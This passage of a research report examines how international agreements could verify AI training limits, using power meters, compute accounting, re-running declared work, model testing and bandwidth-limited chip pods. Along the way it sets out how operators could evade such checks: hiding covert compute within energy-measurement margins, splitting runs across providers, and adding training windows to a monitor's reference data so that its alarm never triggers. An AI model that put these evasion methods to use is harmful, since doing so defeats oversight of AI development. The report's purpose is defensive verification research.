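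*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also uses a real training record and describes faster fluctuations, between 5 and 30 Hz, within the high-power part of the slow cycle. These might give a verifier a second feature to check, but a meter taking only two readings a second could not measure them properly.

Evidence from the grid side of the meter is harder to interpret. Engineers at Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, noticed power swings at a substation serving a data centre. The swings appeared after a nearby line failed, so they looked like a sign of grid instability. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) examined a much longer record in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* and concluded that the behaviour was "akin to load cycling". Cheerla gives the frequency as about 0.40 Hz and attributes the swings to the data centre's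 workload.

This is useful evidence that a slow cycle can pass through a building's power equipment and remain visible from the grid. It is weaker evidence of training, because 0.40 Hz is slightly below the range that Ko and Zhu use for training, inside the one they use for fine-tuning, and close to the controller cycle on the A100. Unsynchronised controllers would be unlikely to cause such a visible swing across a whole site, so a shared workload is the better explanation, but the frequency is not enough to identify that workload.

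Other oscillations at real sites have been too fast to confuse with the training cadence, as long as the meter filters them out. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists the 14.7 Hz case in Virginia, one of about 11 Hz at a Meta data centre and one of about 23 Hz on the Texas grid.

Few other measurements are available. Participants at a NASPI webinar in March 2026 said that very few public power records of AI training came from actual facilities (NASPI, 2026). Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave on the grid and found no site-specific model that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance it had not been fitted to. Those models mostly concern grid faults, but the finding is a reason for caution about any simulated data centre. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, though they do not yet have the equipment.

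## Measuring the size of a training run and the kind of model

A power meter or a current probe may reveal that a data centre is training a model, but many proposed limits would permit small runs and forbid large ones. To enforce such a limit, a verifier needs to know the run's total compute. If the rule depends on what the model can do or what it is for, the verifier also needs to know something about the model.

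### Compute accounting

The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a share of its peak speed. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Inspectors can count chips, manufacturers publish peak speeds, and a power meter can show roughly when a run started and stopped. But utilisation depends on the developer's code, which the verifier normally cannot see.

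If 32,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, trained a model for 90 days at full utilisation, they would perform 2.49 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Utilisation | Training compute | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 40% | 9.95 × 10²⁵ | No, but only just |
| 50% | 1.24 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

A verifier who knew only that utilisation was between 30% and 50% could not tell whether this run had crossed a threshold of 10²⁶. Published figures for real runs fall in the middle of that range. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the AI verification company Lucid Computing, cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3 405B and 36–41% for INTELLECT-1, a model trained across several sites. The run in the example would be below the threshold at 38% utilisation and above it at 43%.

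Peak speed is also uncertain because it depends on the format the chip uses to store numbers. Nvidia's A100, for example, is half as fast in one common training format as in 16-bit formats, so guessing the wrong format would double or halve the estimate.

The rule must also define what counts as an operation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, so the chips do more arithmetic than the training method requires. A developer near the threshold would prefer to leave the repeated work out of the count, but a power meter measures the energy used for all the arithmetic.

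The operator's declaration provides a cross-check. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. In the example, this implies a plausible utilisation of 39%. If the operator had declared only 20 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 19%, and the verifier would want to know why the chips had run so slowly. Baker and colleagues list unexpectedly slow declared work and higher power use than that work needs as signs of undeclared computing.

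Scher and Thiergart suggest applying the same accounting to a whole site. The operator would keep a register of what its chips did, the verifier would check the entries, and the operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

### How weakly energy limits hidden work

Every operation uses energy, so a site's electricity use might seem to limit how much hidden computing could have taken place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how strong this limit is. They assumed that the verifier had a perfect meter and that the declared work had really run. The energy then has three parts:

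total energy = declared operations × energy for each + hidden operations × energy for each + overhead

The verifier measures only the chip's total power draw. On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A verifier has to allow for the higher figure, so an operator whose declared work uses less could use the difference for hidden work. A hidden operation on 8-bit integers could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. The overhead, the power the chip draws without doing any declared work, could be from 60 to 101 watts.

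Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. Measured as a fraction of the same capacity, the hidden work can be no more than the smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression is the energy limit. Its 2.14 is 1.09 picojoules, the range of uncertainty in the declared work's energy, divided by 0.51, and its 0.26 comes from the overhead. The second expression is the time limit, which has a factor of 2 because the A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Both limits equal 1.16 when h is 0.42, so at worst the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most work the chip could have done in its declared format.

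This figure may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every condition favours the operator at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with extra work. The most extra work they hid was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for their A100 lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The limit tightens as the verifier learns or assumes more:

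| What the verifier knows or assumes, with each row adding to the one above | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the language-model calculations tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout, which narrows the overhead | 0.059 |

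Reducing the figure from 1.16 to 0.34 requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method of checking this is ready for use. Without the clock speed, running the work again barely lowers the figure, which stays near 1. They also note that a hidden training run would probably use 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit integers, which would reduce 1.16 to 0.66 and 0.34 to 0.23.

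The 100-megawatt site from the earlier example could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at full utilisation. If the A100 fractions held there, the verifier described in the second row could not exclude a hidden run of 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. The verifier described in the last row could reduce this to 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, but the hidden run could still exceed 10²⁶ over a full year. These figures are only a rough guide, since Kimpson and colleagues tested one model of chip, read its energy use from the chip's own counter and did not extend the calculation to a whole facility. Still, an energy meter alone looks far too weak to enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ operations at a large site.

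### Runs spread over providers or periods

Measuring compute at only one site can also miss part of a run. A developer may use several data centres because no single one has enough free chips, or may resume training an old model months later. A developer may also divide a run to keep each part below the reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this with splitting a large bank deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report.

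They argue that cloud companies could detect divided runs with records they mostly keep already. Each company would identify its customers and report their large jobs to a central body, which would add up jobs that might belong together. The case for this rests on three observations:

- Dividing a run does not reduce the total compute it needs, so the sum is the same however many parts there are.
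- An operator can disguise a job by adding other activity, but cannot remove the computing that training requires.
- Parts that train at the same time normally have to exchange updates. Even if new methods cut this traffic a thousandfold, the remainder would be large and regular enough to notice.

Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants a finished model within about 18 months. They count their method as a success if evading it would take three years or more, because the model would be outdated by then, so they do not try to catch every run.

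This argument rests on reasoning, not experiment, and applying it could produce many false alarms. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes an average of about 10¹⁸ per second, roughly the peak speed of 1,000 chips like those in the earlier example. A company could easily use that many chips to serve a popular model. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer training runs, and expect the number of inspections to be manageable because few companies can afford frontier training.

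The method also relies on honest cloud companies, so a state's own data centres would still need foreign inspectors or meters. Even if the companies were honest, the central body would have to cover several countries. Otherwise, a developer could do part of a training run in a country it did not cover.

Seferis and Fist identify one technical risk to detection, that developers could learn to train the parts of a large model almost independently. The experiments they cite used four servers with eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters, far below the frontier. *Beyond Training* (2026) is more pessimistic, and argues that low-communication methods already make the activity at each site look like work unrelated to AI. That would defeat a search for one large, concentrated run but not a complete count of chips and chip-hours, which is much harder to achieve.

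### Reinforcement learning

The accounting formula works best when all the chips in a run are visibly training. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts, most of them may be generating text. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the total into three parts:

total compute = generating attempts + scoring them + updating the model

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers used 20 servers to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and eight to update it. They estimate that generation took about five times as much compute as the updates, and about 14 times as much in another case. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70% of computing resources when answers are up to 16,000 tokens long.

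Suppose a verifier detects only the operations used for updates, and counts 10²⁵. If generation took five times as many, the run's total would be 6 × 10²⁵, below a 10²⁶ threshold. If it took 14 times as many, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁶, above it. A rule that counted only updates would be easier to check, but would ignore most of the computing that improved the model.

Updates may also be harder to detect here than in ordinary training. In one representative Olmo 3 run, each step lasted about 1,000 seconds, and the updating chips trained for only 125 of them. A power meter used to detect a one-second rhythm might therefore register it for an eighth of the time.

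The generating chips differ in some ways from chips that serve the public. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that both run the same software, but every update changes the model on the generating chips, and the slowest attempts delay the next update. A verifier who could monitor the network might therefore look for new parameters arriving at regular intervals. This idea is promising, but the 2026 detection studies did not test it.

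### Capability and purpose

Even a correct measurement of compute would not show what the model can do. Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less effective over time, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Seferis and Fist cite a 2024 estimate that this reduction is about a factor of three each year. If the parties lowered the threshold to keep up, verifiers would have to detect smaller and smaller runs.

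Judging a model by the size of its training run can also overestimate its capability, because a developer who disguises training wastes compute.

Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model benefits from compute used earlier. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of such outputs takes about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 0.2% of a 10²⁶ threshold. Producing the outputs is inference, and the training looks like any other small run. However, Lucid Computing reports that no published method for combining many small models in this way yet matches the quality of training one very large model directly.

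Signatures can reveal a model's architecture. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked it out from a chip's magnetic emissions or memory traffic, although nobody was trying to stop them. Knowing the architecture would help a verifier estimate the number of parameters, and therefore the size of the run. But the architecture is also a trade secret, so operators would have good reason to object to sensors that could reveal it.

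The architecture would not reveal the model's purpose. Two developers could train identical networks on the same number of tokens, one on medical records and the other on military reports, and the chips would carry out the same sequence of multiplications. The values being multiplied would differ, which can change the energy use slightly, but none of the published detectors can infer the subject of the training data from such differences. The nuclear and conventional cruise missiles in Cuba had different warheads that an inspector could have looked for, but many AI models have no such part, because a general model that summarises reports for a hospital can do the same for an army.

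Baker and colleagues list military limits among the rules that states might want to verify by examining an operator's models, data and code. The data and code would be much more useful than any power record for checking limits on a model's purpose, but even they could not show how the owner would use a general model after training.

### Running declared work again

A verifier can check a declaration by repeating small parts of the training run. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used. The operator also gives the verifier a hash of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Later, the verifier picks random segments of the run, reruns each from one saved copy to the next, and checks whether the result matches the later copy.

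Random selection keeps the cost low. If a fraction f of the segments are false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments were false, checking 300 would catch the operator 95% of the time. In a run of 100,000 equal segments, this would mean repeating 0.3% of the run. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation could finish the check in about nine days. If only 0.1% of the segments were false, the chance of detection would fall to 26%, but those segments would account for only 10²³ operations, too few to hide a large run.

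Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a trusted cluster. The verifier would supply and guard the computers, while the operator would control what information left the building.

Comparing the results is difficult because chips often add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding, so an honest repetition may not match exactly. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult in training that developers have optimised for speed, and instead compares the calculated changes to the model's parameters, accepting small differences. A tolerance wide enough to avoid false alarms might let a false segment pass. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might construct records that pass the check without having done the declared work, so the verifier would need further tests of the data and code.

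*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the work further by repeating only chosen layers and steps. The repeated work runs inside a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The method is meant for customers checking a company's fine-tuning or inference. A rival state would also have to trust the processor's maker, which is a much stronger assumption.

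Repeating declared work can show that it happened, but cannot rule out undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this gap with a schematic design for a gateway that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. Verifiers could then compare the declared work with this independent record.

Trusted computers might also help protect the reference recordings that Kimpson's current monitor relies on. In one of his tests, adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one hidden run to zero. Verifiers could avoid this by repeating the declared work on their own chips and recording it there, but those recordings would then have to match the monitored chips closely enough to be useful.

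### Testing the declared model

Testing the finished model gives the most direct evidence for a rule about capability. Scher and Thiergart identify three requirements: the operator must supply the right model, the test must not leak either side's secrets, and the test must measure the property in question.

Hashes can help with the first. If the model's files have the same hash at the end of training, during the test and in service, the operator has not swapped them. Running the test inside secure hardware can help with the second, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state. The third may be the hardest, because the science of testing AI models is young. A poor result may mean that a model lacks a dangerous skill, or only that the testers failed to bring it out.

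A test result can also quickly become outdated. Seferis and Fist cite work in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from an openly available model. Someone with a copy of an approved model could therefore change its behaviour with a training run far below any proposed compute threshold. Verifiers would have to control the model's files or retest it after each change, and neither is possible once the model is public.

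### Limiting bandwidth between chips

Verifiers could avoid some of these difficulties if the chips in a data centre were bad at training large models. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while serving one mainly requires a small group of chips to receive questions and return answers. Scher and Thiergart suggested dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would limit what the equipment could do, like the functional differences that SALT II required for bombers, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code.

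Lucid Computing has published a more detailed version. Each group, or pod, would have 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, enough to serve a model with an estimated 6 trillion parameters. A device at the edge of the pod would limit traffic to one gigabit per second in each direction, which the company calculates is at least twice what a busy inference service needs. A router would send each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, so that pods could not easily pass data to one another.

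Lucid Computing estimates that these restrictions would make it at least 350 times slower to train a new model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the one the pods serve. The main steps of its calculation are:

1. The data needed to train the model would fill the memory of at least 16 pods. For each token, intermediate results would cross between pods 30 times, which adds up to about one megabyte.
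2. Without the limit, each pod could process 12,000 tokens per second, which would require about 12 gigabytes of traffic per second. The limit allows 0.125 gigabytes, so training would be about 94 times slower.
3. Because the router chooses pods at random, only about one delivery in 16 would reach a pod that could use it. This raises the penalty to about 1,500.
4. If the developer compressed the data to a quarter of their size, the penalty would fall to about 380, which the company gives as roughly 350.

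The penalty depends on the assumptions. Several favour the evader, such as the assumption that chips never fail and never wait for one another, while others favour the design. If the traffic limit were ten times higher, the penalty would be ten times smaller. If the operator could choose which pods shared a router, the penalty might fall to 25, so Lucid Computing wants auditors to assign pods at random and keep reshuffling them. Two unproven advances in training methods could together reduce the penalty to about 140. It would also be smaller for a model only twice the size of the current one.

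The 350-fold estimate needs outside scrutiny, but no independent assessment appears to be public. Lucid Computing says that an AI research tool generated the analysis behind it, and that nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predates the design but criticises bandwidth limits in general. It cites Google DeepMind research that cut the communication needed for large-scale training by a factor of about 100, and recommends using bandwidth limits only alongside methods that track total compute.

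That criticism is weakest for the case Lucid Computing analysed. Most low-communication methods require each group of chips to hold a complete copy of everything needed for training, and a 60-trillion-parameter model would not fit in a pod. The criticism is stronger for smaller models that do fit. The company says its design would also make combining pods inefficient for these models, but does not estimate how inefficient.

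A single pod could still train models. By Lucid Computing's figures, it could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so it would need 11 years to reach 10²⁶. That would make it very hard to train a large new model in one pod, but would leave ample capacity for fine-tuning, distillation and some reinforcement learning. Lucid Computing's claim does not cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning within one pod, or models small enough to train in one. The company would leave these to a later system that repeats declared work.

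The design would also burden honest operators. A model could no longer search the web or run programs from inside its pod, so other computers would have to do this and send back the results. Random routing would prevent a pod from keeping a conversation in memory between messages, so users' software would have to resend the whole conversation each time. In return, the verifier would not need to see the model or its users' data.

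Inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a hidden cable or a wireless link between pods. If an operator expelled the inspectors, it could remove the traffic limits and reconnect the chips, much as the United States could restore the nuclear equipment in its B-52s. The limits would still give some warning, depending on how long the rewiring took. The parties would also have to revise the limits whenever they agreed to permit larger models, because a pod big enough to serve a larger model could also train a larger one.
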